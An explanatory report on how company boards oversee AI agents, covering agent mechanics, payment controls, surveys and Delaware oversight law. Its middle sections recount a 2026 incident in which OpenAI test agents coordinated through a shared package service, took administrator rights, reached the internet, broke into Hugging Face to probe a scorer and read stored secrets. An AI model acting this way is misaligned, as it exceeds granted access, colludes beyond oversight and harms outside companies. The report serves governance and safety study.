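# Board oversight of AI agents: catastrophic failure, audit records, shutdown and incentives

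## What AI agents are and what a board does

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools so that it can take actions, often many in a row, without a person approving each one. A tool is any software the model can run, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends a payment. Companies now use agents to pay invoices, change software and run experiments, often with nobody checking each action beforehand. The board of directors, the small group that shareholders elect to oversee a company, is still responsible for the results. Many agent errors are small, and a manager can correct them. A board is mainly concerned with catastrophic failure, meaning harm that would threaten the company's survival, kill people or seriously damage outsiders. It needs to know whether the company could foresee such a failure, stop it, and find out afterwards what happened.

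### How an agent works

A language model on its own takes in text and produces more text. Engineers turn it into an agent by wrapping it in an ordinary program that runs a loop. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools with descriptions. The model's output names a tool and the inputs for it. The program runs that tool, adds the result to the text, and passes the text back to the model, which produces its next request. The loop continues until the model's output indicates that the task is finished or the program reaches a limit, such as a maximum number of steps.

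A hypothetical company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent can make up to 30 payments a minute, each of at most $20,000. When an invoice arrives, the model reads it and requests the matching purchase order, which the program fetches from the accounting system. The model compares the two amounts and requests a payment. The program sends the instruction to the bank and receives a confirmation number, and the agent moves on to the next invoice.

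The model only produces a request for a payment, and the surrounding program carries it out. Before the program does so, the company can refuse the payment, hold it for a person to review or record it. The $20,000 ceiling should be enforced at this point, in code that checks every request. If the ceiling appears only in the model's written instructions, the model will probably stay under it most of the time, but the program won't block a payment that exceeds it.

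To use the accounting system or the bank's payment service, the agent needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that lets it in. The bank's computers check that the credential is valid and covers the operation, but they cannot check whether the company owes the money. An agent's credentials therefore set the limit on what it can do, whatever its task. An agent assigned only to read invoices can still change suppliers' bank details if its credential permits it.

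Before an agent gets live credentials, engineers can run it in a sandbox, an isolated test environment meant to keep its actions from having outside consequences. For the payments agent, this might be a copy of the accounting system with fictitious suppliers and a mock bank. AI developers also use sandboxes, including to test for dangerous abilities such as breaking into computers. Tests do not always stay contained. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

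### Why agents strain ordinary oversight

Most corporate controls rely on a person to review a recommendation before it takes effect. INFORMS's *The Agentic Governance Gap* (2026) argues that companies adopt agents largely to avoid the delay this person causes, so they remove the check on purpose. The column, from a professional society for operations research, offers no data, but arithmetic supports its argument for the payments agent. If a clerk needs two minutes to check a payment properly, 60 clerks would have to work without a break to keep up with 30 payments a minute, and the company would have no reason to own the agent. At full speed, the agent can send $600,000 a minute, or $36 million in an hour when nobody is watching.

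When companies stop requiring a person "in the loop" to approve each action, they usually put a person "on the loop", who watches the agent's activity and can step in. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *On the 2026 Board Agenda* (2026) describes the adequacy of on-the-loop oversight as a key area of focus for companies that begin to deploy agents. For a payments agent, adequacy depends on whether the watcher can pick out a bad payment among thousands and act before much money has gone. Someone who reads an hourly summary effectively learns of bad payments too late to do this.

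A company can run hundreds of agent instances (running copies) of the same model, which makes this harder. Instances with the same instructions tend to share blind spots, so a forged invoice that gets past one has a good chance of getting past the rest. A second instance set to review the first one's work may therefore add less protection than a second human clerk would, because clerks make somewhat different mistakes and may catch each other's.

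An agent's access to systems can also weaken financial controls. Finance departments have long separated certain jobs. For example, one employee adds suppliers to the books and another pays them, so a fraud needs two people. An agent with credentials for both jobs removes that protection, possibly without anyone having decided to remove it. An INFORMS column uses the term "autonomy creep" for how this happens. A team adds a permission for one workflow, the permission becomes available in every task the agent touches, and nobody reviews what the combined permissions allow. The column also describes agents that hand work to other agents, where one agent's error has fed into another's decision before any person knew of a problem.

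An agent can also behave in ways that nobody specified. Programmers write conventional software line by line, and after an error an investigator can usually find the line responsible. A model's behaviour comes from training on large amounts of text and practice tasks, and even its developer learns much of what it will do only by testing it. Instructions narrow the range of behaviour but don't fully determine it, and they can be wrong themselves. In *From systems of record to systems of trust*, an opinion piece for the World Economic Forum, Sharma imagines a procurement agent with the goal of cutting costs. It stays within its instructions at every step, but renegotiates contracts so effectively that a critical supplier collapses.

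Sharma goes further and says that an agent's true failure is rarely a breakdown and is usually great competence applied to a flawed measure. That seems too strong, because INFORMS mentions familiar kinds of breakdown, with agents that repeated a faulty instruction endlessly and agents that called the wrong system with powerful credentials. The distinction matters to a board because the remedies differ. A hard limit on payments will contain an agent stuck in a loop, but it won't correct a bad goal, which someone has to question.

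### Who does what in a company

The chief executive and the managers below run the agents. They choose the model, decide which tools and credentials an agent gets, watch it work and switch it off. A board can't do this because it meets only at intervals and many of its members have other jobs. It also doesn't always discuss AI when it meets. In a survey of 772 board members by the consulting firm Protiviti and BoardProspects, 26% said their boards discuss AI at every meeting (*Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting*, 2026).

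The board oversees AI agents through its authority over the people who run them. It sets limits on the risks management may take. It appoints the chief executive and decides senior executives' pay, so it can influence whether they gain more from a fast rollout than from a safe one. It receives reports, can demand better ones, and can order a halt. Directors also have a legal duty to set up a way of learning about serious risks and to act on warnings.

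With the payments agent, the finance team would reasonably choose the ceiling on a single payment. The board would set a broader limit on how much the company can lose through such an agent before somebody stops it, and would ask management to show that the ceiling, the speed and the stopping time together keep losses within that limit. Directors can also decide that no agent will make payments until an investigation ends. But they can't act quickly enough to stop an agent in an emergency, because at $600,000 a minute the money would be gone before they could arrange to talk. Someone on duty must therefore already have the authority to stop the agent.

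Boards hand detailed work to committees. The audit committee oversees the company's accounts and outside auditors, and often risk as well. Deloitte's *Board governance in 2026* says the committee's work includes overseeing how a company identifies, evaluates and manages key risks, and whether this fits its risk appetite, meaning the amount and kind of risk it has chosen to accept. Some companies, especially banks, have a separate risk committee. Internal audit is a group of employees who test whether controls work as managers describe them. It usually reports to both the audit committee and the chief executive, so that a manager cannot hide an unwelcome finding. An internal auditor could send the payments agent a test invoice for $20,001 and see whether the agent pays it.

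People can disagree about how much of a board's attention to AI should go to controls of this kind. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* lists six actions for boards, and only the last two mention risk. The first four cover the business transformation, where to lead or exit, talent and culture, and a workforce of people and agents. PwC sells advice on such transformations, though the order is sensible enough for a board worried about falling behind. But a board could complete the first four actions and still not know which of its company's agents can move money.

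### Developers and deployers

The company that builds a model is its developer, and the company that puts an agent to work is the deployer. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs agents on its own models. A developer's board can see and stop quite different things from a deployer's board.

A developer's management knows how the model was trained, what the safety tests found and which problems remained unsolved at release. It can retrain or restrict the model, and if customers use the model through the developer's servers, management can withdraw it from every customer at once. The board can ask management for any of this information or action. A developer knows far less about the setting in which a customer's agent works. It may see the text of a payment request but have no way to tell whether the supplier exists, and it does not control the credentials that the customer has issued.

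The deployer, by contrast, decides what the agent can reach and can record everything the agent does in its systems. It can also revoke the agent's access within minutes if it has prepared for that, but it cannot inspect the model's training. If the payments agent starts approving invoices it used to reject, the deployer can see the change and cut the agent off, but it may have to ask the developer whether a model update caused the change. A deployer that downloads an openly published model and runs it on its own machines avoids surprise updates and can modify the model. It still cannot inspect the original training, and the developer cannot recall that copy if a fault is found.

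So a deployer's board has to put most of its effort into what the agent can access, what limits it has and how it can be stopped, because the company has real control over these. For the model itself, the board has to get what assurance it can from contracts and the developer's published tests. A developer's board also has to deal with the risk that one fault in a model can appear at thousands of customers on the same day.

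Many deployers do not choose a model, because the agent comes as part of accounting or customer-service software they already use. They are still deployers, but they get the model through another company rather than directly from its developer.

### How widely companies use agents, and how ready boards are

The most useful recent figures come from a survey that the polling firm Censuswide ran for IBM in September 2026. It covered 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM, which paid for the survey, sells AI systems and tools to govern them, so it has an interest in a finding that governance lags. As Nordqvist (2026) points out in *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, the answers are executives' own reports and were not independently audited.

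According to IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 35% of respondents had agents in production, and 37% said their governance was designed to scale with the use of agents. Nearly all (98%) had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a board committee dedicated to AI. But respondents disagreed about which role is accountable for harm that an agent causes, and only 17% chose the most common answer, the chief information or technology officer. In a separate study that June, IBM (2026) reported that two-thirds of the chief information and technology officers it surveyed are accountable for AI systems they do not fully control.

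In the September survey, 56% of executives said that when their company wants to deploy AI faster than its rules are ready for, it goes ahead within agreed risk limits, while a third said it waits. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk created by gaps in their AI governance. If both figures are shares of the whole sample, at least 19% of respondents work at companies that go ahead within agreed limits without such an estimate. Among respondents IBM surveyed, 54% acknowledged gaps in how their governance covers AI from vendors and partners, and only 21% monitored third-party AI risk continuously.

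Estimates of adoption depend heavily on what a survey counts. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's figures for separate business functions, which are 9% for agents in service operations and 5% in strategy and corporate finance, the nearest category to the payments agent. These are compatible with IBM's much higher 35%, which can include a company with a single agent anywhere. Agents that handle money still appear to be fairly uncommon, so many boards have time to set limits before their companies deploy one.

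NACD, the US association of corporate directors, found in June 2026 that 65% of 132 public-company directors placed AI among the top issues for their board's next quarter, compared with 27% in early 2025. But in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covered about 600 directors of US public companies, 71% said their board needs stronger AI skills to oversee effectively. Europa Press' *El 82% de los consejeros ve deficiente o nula la información* (2026) reports PwC's finding that 82% of directors of listed US companies rate the information they get on AI's results and risks as fair, poor or absent. A tolerant director would accept some of the reports rated "fair", so the share with inadequate information is presumably smaller.

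## How a failure unfolded at OpenAI and Hugging Face in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face without being told to by anyone at OpenAI. OpenAI staff had seen related misbehaviour three times in the previous seven weeks, and the work continued each time, once after a two-day pause.

Most of what is known about those decisions is OpenAI's own account, from the technical report it published on 26 August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate study the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). It covers what the agents did, mainly between 7 and 13 July, and does not test OpenAI's account of what its staff knew.

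### The test and the early objections

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. An agent proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. The set includes 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally and that could reach the internet. Many of the agents shared one Artifactory credential.

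Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that stop its commercial models from helping with dangerous hacking, because it wanted to measure the most the models could do.

Months before the incident, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to warn that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing, according to a New York Times story carried by Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees say that no new security measures followed. A Chinese summary of the story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), includes OpenAI's response that it takes every safety report seriously. It also relays staff accounts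 that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the day-to-day security decisions. Staff had also taken broader security concerns to the board, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026).

### Late May: a team sees agents on the internet

On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that could not reach a file it needed left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and Artifactory became an improvised message board for agents that should have been working separately. By 26 May, agents had also used Artifactory to get onto the internet. Around that date, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.

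At least one team therefore knew that two basic protections had failed, the isolation of agents from each other and the block on internet access. The researchers in charge of the training runs could presumably have paused them. OpenAI does not say which team this was, whom it told or why the work continued. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the technical report contains essentially no reasoning by employees. Without that reasoning, readers cannot tell whether the team reported the problem and got no answer, in which case the fault lies with the people above it, or never reported it, in which case the company needs to find out why.

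### 27 June: on-call staff let the run continue

On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym obtained administrator rights over Artifactory. The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI that something was scanning its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. Agents kept using Artifactory heavily for another week, until the load caused an outage late on 4 July.

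The responders apparently did not know about the administrator rights, which OpenAI says it discovered on 5 July, but what they did know was serious enough. The agents' assigned targets were inside the test, while Artifactory was a company system that other work depended on. OpenAI does not explain the responders' advice. One plausible explanation is that a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking, so an alert can seem to show that the test is working.

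It is also unclear who had the final say, because the on-call staff gave advice that somebody else may have had to act on. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists the May sighting and the June alert among the signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

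### 5 to 7 July: shutdown, repair and restart

After the outage, responders found an administrator account in Artifactory that agents had created, along with other changes that gave agents lasting control of the service. On 5 July they took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They then built a replacement, blocked the route agents had used to become administrators, and stopped giving the shared credential to new research work. OpenAI reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes Artifactory, on 6 July. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

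Agents were back on the public internet by six minutes past midnight UTC on 8 July, about a day after the restart at most.

The restart is the hardest decision in the case to defend. Stopping on 27 June would have interrupted work in progress, but by 5 July the service was already down, and the managers responsible only had to keep the tests off for longer. They also knew by then that agents had taken over a company system.

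OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, says that the leaders handling the 5 July incident did not know about the message board or understand what communication between the agents meant. One team had seen the message board in May and responders had identified it again on 27 June, but this knowledge did not reach the people deciding whether to restart.

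Knowing that agents had been pooling their discoveries for weeks might have changed the decision, because it would have given people reason to expect the agents to look for another way through. Someone who saw only a compromised service would repair it, as OpenAI did. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page from September, that it first understood even the Hugging Face break-in primarily as a security issue. Only later did it see that the cause was misaligned behaviour, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways the company did not intend.

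### 8 to 13 July: the break-in

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests. On 8 July one of them set up a new message board in the rebuilt Artifactory, and more than 50 others joined within hours. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents had used it by 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. These counts are approximate because the investigators relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts and their data missed some activity. The agents on the board were at most about 6% of those launched.

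On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials that were already exposed on the internet, and posted them for the other agents. On 11 July agents used exposed credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to start running commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from one server process to administrator-level access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that work as one. By 13 July they had run code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and taken credentials for the company's databases and internal messaging. They had also used accounts on four other companies' services.

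METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, although OpenAI had first said that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers, but their reasoning traces show that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results. A few agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Another hesitated over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted a "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

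Staff could have stopped the tests at any point in these days, but none of them knew that an attack was under way. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour, and it ran them on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring, which it expanded after the incident, would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A page would have helped only if the person who received it stopped the run, and on 27 June the staff who answered the alert had advised against stopping it.

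### 16 to 20 July: OpenAI recognises its own agents

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and removed the attackers. It made the attack public on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Its staff had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried it out. They did not know whose model the agents ran on. They reported the case to law enforcement.

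OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer wanting to know whether its own data was safe. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until about a week after the breach (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

OpenAI found out because the agents had meanwhile attacked its own systems. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials connected with Artifactory. The activity that triggered the alert was not part of the Hugging Face attack. Responders began stopping the active ExploitGym runs at 17:37, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. OpenAI does not say when a person first looked at the alert. Between the alert and 17:37, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including some that belonged to the monitoring tool. They also took control of a machine underlying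 the test environment. A payments agent working at full speed could send about $200 million in that time.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials while dealing with its own intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. OpenAI concluded that the two companies were probably investigating the same attack and announced its part in it on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). The announcement mentions regular briefings for the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI describes only briefings held after the discovery, and nothing it has published shows that directors knew of the warnings in May and June.

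### 19 to 29 July: a halt in stages

The first stop orders did not stop everything. OpenAI gives this sequence:

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all, and cut research agents off from Artifactory |
| By 23 July | Reported that all work using the research model's family had shut down, and locked away the model files |
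| 25 July | Stopped all training and inference (running a model to get output) for the research model and for models derived from it |
| 29 July | Found one more version from the same family with a little traffic, and shut it down |

Staff blocked the test quickly because they could identify it by name. A research model is harder to withdraw because engineers save many versions of it during training, build other models from it and use them in separate projects. The report on 23 July that all the work had shut down was evidently incomplete, since another version turned up on 29 July. On 28 July, OpenAI had told the public that it had deactivated the research prototype. That may have been true of the particular model it described, but a director who took it to mean that the whole family of models was off would have been wrong. The full halt took ten days from the alert.

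### What OpenAI concedes and how it defends itself

OpenAI wrote in its August technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In the accompanying post, also from August, it wrote "should have" instead, and added that weaknesses in how it handled early warnings contributed to the incident. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) also identifies several missed chances, going back to late May.

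OpenAI's main defence is that it was testing the models without the protections its customers get. After the incident, it reran the hacking tasks with the standard instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products, and the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100. These were OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, but they offer some reassurance to companies that use its commercial agents.

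They are much less reassuring for OpenAI's own board, because a developer has to keep testing models with safeguards off to learn what they can do. The defence also doesn't explain why the monitors were missing. A safeguard that refuses hacking requests would spoil a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that only reads the agents' reasoning and alerts a person wouldn't affect the result unless someone chose to stop the run.

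OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its customers' data or its products, and that it never intended to release the research model. The statement about data covers only OpenAI's customers. At Hugging Face, agents copied material from private datasets, including a 731-megabyte file from a user's account. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

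Whether this failure was catastrophic depends on where a board sets its threshold. Hugging Face survived, and there are no reports of physical harm. But the agents had administrator-level access to another company's live systems, and no one who could switch them off knew it. OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It paused part of the training of its latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena that same week, and that other states' attorneys general had asked it to preserve internal documents.

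## What directors answer for and how they stay informed

OpenAI's directors may not have known about the warnings of May and June 2026. Whether directors are to blame for what they don't know is an old question in corporate law, and most of the answers come from Delaware, where OpenAI and most other large US companies are incorporated. Its courts expect directors to try in good faith to set up a way of learning about serious risks, and to act on serious warnings once they have them, but not to know everything. Lawyers call this the *Caremark* duty, after the 1996 case that established it.

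### How Delaware's courts built the duty

*Caremark* was a suit over a health-care company's alleged violations of the law. The judge, William Allen, wrote that a board should satisfy itself that the company's reporting system will bring it the right information in time. He called the claim that directors failed in this oversight "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a shareholder to win, and such claims have mostly proved hard to win since.

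Delaware's Supreme Court adopted the duty in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Under that decision, directors breach the duty if they completely fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. The case concerned AmSouth, a bank that had paid about $50 million over violations of US anti-money-laundering rules. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *The AmSouth Litigation* (2020), the court upheld the dismissal of a suit against fifteen current and former directors. The board had approved policies, made particular departments responsible for following them, and received periodic reports.

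Either kind of breach requires bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Even gross carelessness isn't enough. Delaware lets a company excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, and most large companies do so, but a company cannot excuse disloyalty, which the courts treat as including bad faith.

Shareholders bring these suits on the company's behalf, and any money recovered goes to the company. Directors normally decide whether a company sues, so the shareholders must first show that the board could not decide impartially, usually because at least half of its members would probably be liable themselves. Judges dismiss most cases at this stage. They ask whether the allegations would be enough if they were true, so when a suit survives, the shareholders have not yet proved anything against the directors.

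In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Strine (2019), writing for the Supreme Court, allowed a shareholder's suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker, to proceed. The company's tests had found listeria, a dangerous bacterium, five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. In 2015 an outbreak killed three people, and Blue Bell recalled all its products and laid off more than a third of its workforce. The lower court had dismissed the suit, reasoning that Blue Bell had safety controls and that the shareholder's real complaint was that they had worked badly. On the facts alleged, though, the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule that management must report on it. The minutes of its 2014 meetings mention sanitation once, when a manager told directors that an outside audit had gone well.

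The directors answered that regulators inspected the plants, that employees had safety manuals, and that management reported regularly on "operational issues". Strine replied that this showed only that management was following routine rules, not that there was a system for informing the board. A company that uses agents could make the same mistake by relying on its IT department's security certificates, which may be valid but which directors may never see.

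Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn has ruled both against and for Boeing's directors on this question. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the directors, and Zurn let the suit proceed in 2021. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and committed it to broad changes in governance, including more safety reporting to the board. In January 2024, a door plug blew off a Boeing jet at about 15,000 feet because workers had removed its bolts during a repair and not put them back. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case in August, in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*.

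By the time the door plug blew off, Boeing's board was discussing airplane safety at every meeting and receiving detailed reports on manufacturing problems. The shareholders drew 95 pages of supposed warnings from those reports. Zurn replied that this approach risked treating thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) note in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety, although the shareholders accused it of pushing an unsafe production schedule.

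So a board can meet its legal duty of oversight and still preside over a serious accident. Boeing's directors received plenty of information about repairs in general, but the workers had not recorded removing those particular bolts. A board that wants to prevent a catastrophic failure has to do more than the duty requires.

### When a warning about an agent would count

Zurn's test for a "red flag" is demanding. The warning must be clear enough for directors to see that the company is breaking the law or heading for serious harm. It must also point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm, and the directors must have consciously ignored the warning. Reports that Boeing had an inexperienced workforce did not meet this test.

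Zurn also distinguishes business risks, which directors may weigh, from legal obligations, which they may not choose to break. The opinion quotes a 2022 ruling whose judge knew of no Delaware case that had imposed liability solely for failing to monitor a business risk. This distinction could decide many cases about agents. If the payments agent sends $36 million to fraudsters in an hour, the company has lost its own money through poor controls, and shareholders would struggle to hold the directors liable. They would have a much stronger case if the agent kept paying suppliers under US sanctions and the directors had read about it and done nothing. An agent that breaks into another company's computers is harder to classify, because the law forbids people to do this on purpose but nobody at OpenAI intended the intrusion.

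The signs that OpenAI staff saw would probably pass part of Zurn's test because they were closely related to the later harm. In May and June, agents misused the same package service that they used to escape in July. But shareholders would also have to show that directors received those warnings. If directors didn't, shareholders would have to argue that the board had no working system for receiving them, and the existence of a Safety and Security Committee would count heavily against that argument. The uncomfortable result is that directors can be legally safer when a warning stops two levels below the board than when it reaches them, as long as they made a real effort to set up a route for it.

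No Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI by mid-May 2026, according to Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims*. They add that it is often hard to understand why a model behaves as it does, which complicates monitoring. Directors could argue in their defence that this made a failure impossible to foresee. Shareholders could reply that a board needs more reporting on a system that nobody fully understands. The shareholders' argument seems stronger where simple limits would have contained the harm, since a company can cap an agent's payments without understanding the model.

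Boards also have less law to guide them on AI than on accounting. *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, by the law firm Akin, gives the example of audit committees, which public companies must staff with independent directors and govern with a written charter. A board that follows those rules can cite them as a baseline. AI regulation has few equivalent rules, and Akin warns that a patchwork of controls run by operating teams won't satisfy the board's oversight duty.

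Very few oversight claims reach trial. An $8 billion claim by Meta's shareholders went to trial on 16 July 2025 and settled the next day. An article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog calls it perhaps the first such trial to involve a public company's director. A trial of Blue Bell directors ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, although their testimony about the company's reporting had surprised the court. Judges do allow some new claims to proceed, including one about sexual misconduct that the Court of Chancery allowed against a company's directors and chief executive in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

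Officers, the senior managers who run the company, owe the duty too. Laster (2023), in *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, applied it to David Fairhurst, the company's global head of human resources. Millard, Frank and colleagues, in *Court of Chancery Declines to Dismiss Plaintiffs’ Derivative Claims*, explain that the shareholders had adequately alleged that Fairhurst consciously ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. But five weeks later the court dismissed the suit, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue (Simpson Thacher, *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds*, 2023). Officers answer mainly for their own areas. A head of security could therefore face greater legal risk from AI agents than any director, because the head of security sees the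 alerts.

### British and European standards

British law sets a stricter standard. Under section 174 of the Companies Act 2006, directors must use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in their role, and those with special expertise must meet a higher standard. A British director can breach this duty through carelessness alone. But a shareholder needs a court's permission to pursue a claim on the company's behalf, and such claims are rare, so British directors don't necessarily face more risk in practice.

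Delaware's courts let the board decide who oversees and manages risks, but the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more specific. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models agree to have a board committee or a suitable independent body oversee the gravest risks. They also agree to make particular executives responsible for managing those risks, and the executive who monitors this work may not also run research or product development.

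### Turning the duty into routine

Put side by side, the Blue Bell and Boeing cases show quite concretely what a board needs.

| | Blue Bell before the 2015 outbreak (as alleged) | Boeing in 2022–24 | A company with high-risk agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee | None for food safety | A safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise | One committee with agents named in its charter |
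| Schedule | No regular discussion | Airplane safety at every board meeting | Agents on every agenda |
| Reports | No rule that management must report | Regular reports on risks, incidents and repairs | One page for each meeting |
| Urgent events | Directors not told of positive tests | Serious incidents to reach directors within 24 hours where practicable | A short list of events, with a 24-hour limit |
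| Minutes | One mention of sanitation in 2014 | Detailed enough to help win dismissal | Questions, answers and decisions |

Only about a quarter of the executives in IBM's September survey reported a board committee dedicated to AI. An audit or risk committee can do the work instead if its charter mentions agents and its agenda has room for them. In McKinsey's *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks*, Guy Gecht, who chairs Logitech's board, argues for technology committees because a small group can look more deeply at what a company is doing. Such a committee makes most sense for a developer, or for a deployer whose agents could threaten its survival. For the company with one payments agent, the audit committee would be the natural choice because it already oversees payments.

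Solway and Flynn (2026), in *Stop Hallucinating*, recommend that AI appear on the agenda of every board meeting. Even so, a board that meets every two months could hear about a July break-in in September. Some events therefore have to reach the committee's chair at once, and the board should write down which ones. A reasonable list for agents would be:

- An agent has used a system or credential that nobody gave it.
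- An agent has hidden its actions or evaded monitoring.
- An attempt to stop an agent has failed or taken much longer than planned.
- An agent has seriously harmed someone outside the company, or caused a loss above the board's limit.
- A manager wants to restart agents after any of these events.

Under a 24-hour rule, an OpenAI director would have learned of the agents' takeover of the package service by 6 July, the day before tests resumed. If the director had then asked whether agents had done anything similar before, somebody might have connected the May sighting with the June alert. The question might also have made no difference, because the leaders who would have answered it did not yet see how much the agents' messages mattered.

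The list of events that prompt a call to a director has to stay short. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", and Zurn quoted them with approval. Agents in a hacking test set off alerts constantly, so a director who received every alert would soon stop reading them. Somebody outside the team that runs the agents, such as the chief risk officer, should decide which events qualify and be able to call the chair without asking the chief executive. Calling a director does not meet the separate deadlines for telling regulators.

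Minutes matter because Delaware shareholders can demand a company's records before they sue. After the first Boeing ruling, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (2021) advised boards to document their oversight in a form they could hand over. In the case decided in 2026, shareholders used Boeing's reports as material for their lawsuit and lost, which should reassure directors who worry that a detailed record will help shareholders sue. Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) recommends recording, at the time, how the board engages with the risks that management reports.

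Blue Bell's minutes for April 2014 record that plant operations "were discussed briefly". An entry that reads "AI was discussed" would be no more useful. A better entry would record that directors asked how long it takes to stop the payments agent, that management had never measured it, and that the committee ordered a test before its next meeting. The next minutes should give the result.

### A one-page report on agents

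Two published models for such a report overlap a good deal. Corporate Board Member's *AI Trust Is A Board-Level Issue*, by a former executive at several financial companies and Amazon, proposes five headings: exposure, performance, drift (changes in how a system behaves), incidents and accountability. Solway and Flynn's version also covers near misses, dependence on particular vendors, spending and new regulation. Neither includes the most that an agent could lose before somebody stops it, which should come near the top for a board worried about catastrophic failure.

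A page for the payments agent might look like this, supposing that the last test showed it takes ten minutes to stop:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agents that could do serious harm | One, which pays suppliers; the finance director is responsible for it |
| Largest loss before a stop | $600,000 a minute for ten minutes, or $6 million, compared with the board's limit |
| Who can stop it | The manager on duty, without further approval; date and result of the last test |
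| Changes since the last report | New permissions, updates to the model and any unexplained change in behaviour |
| Incidents and near misses | Each event, including alerts that staff closed without acting, with the reason |
| Overdue repairs | Each known weakness, the person responsible and the date promised |
| Decisions needed | For example, whether to let the agent pay foreign suppliers |

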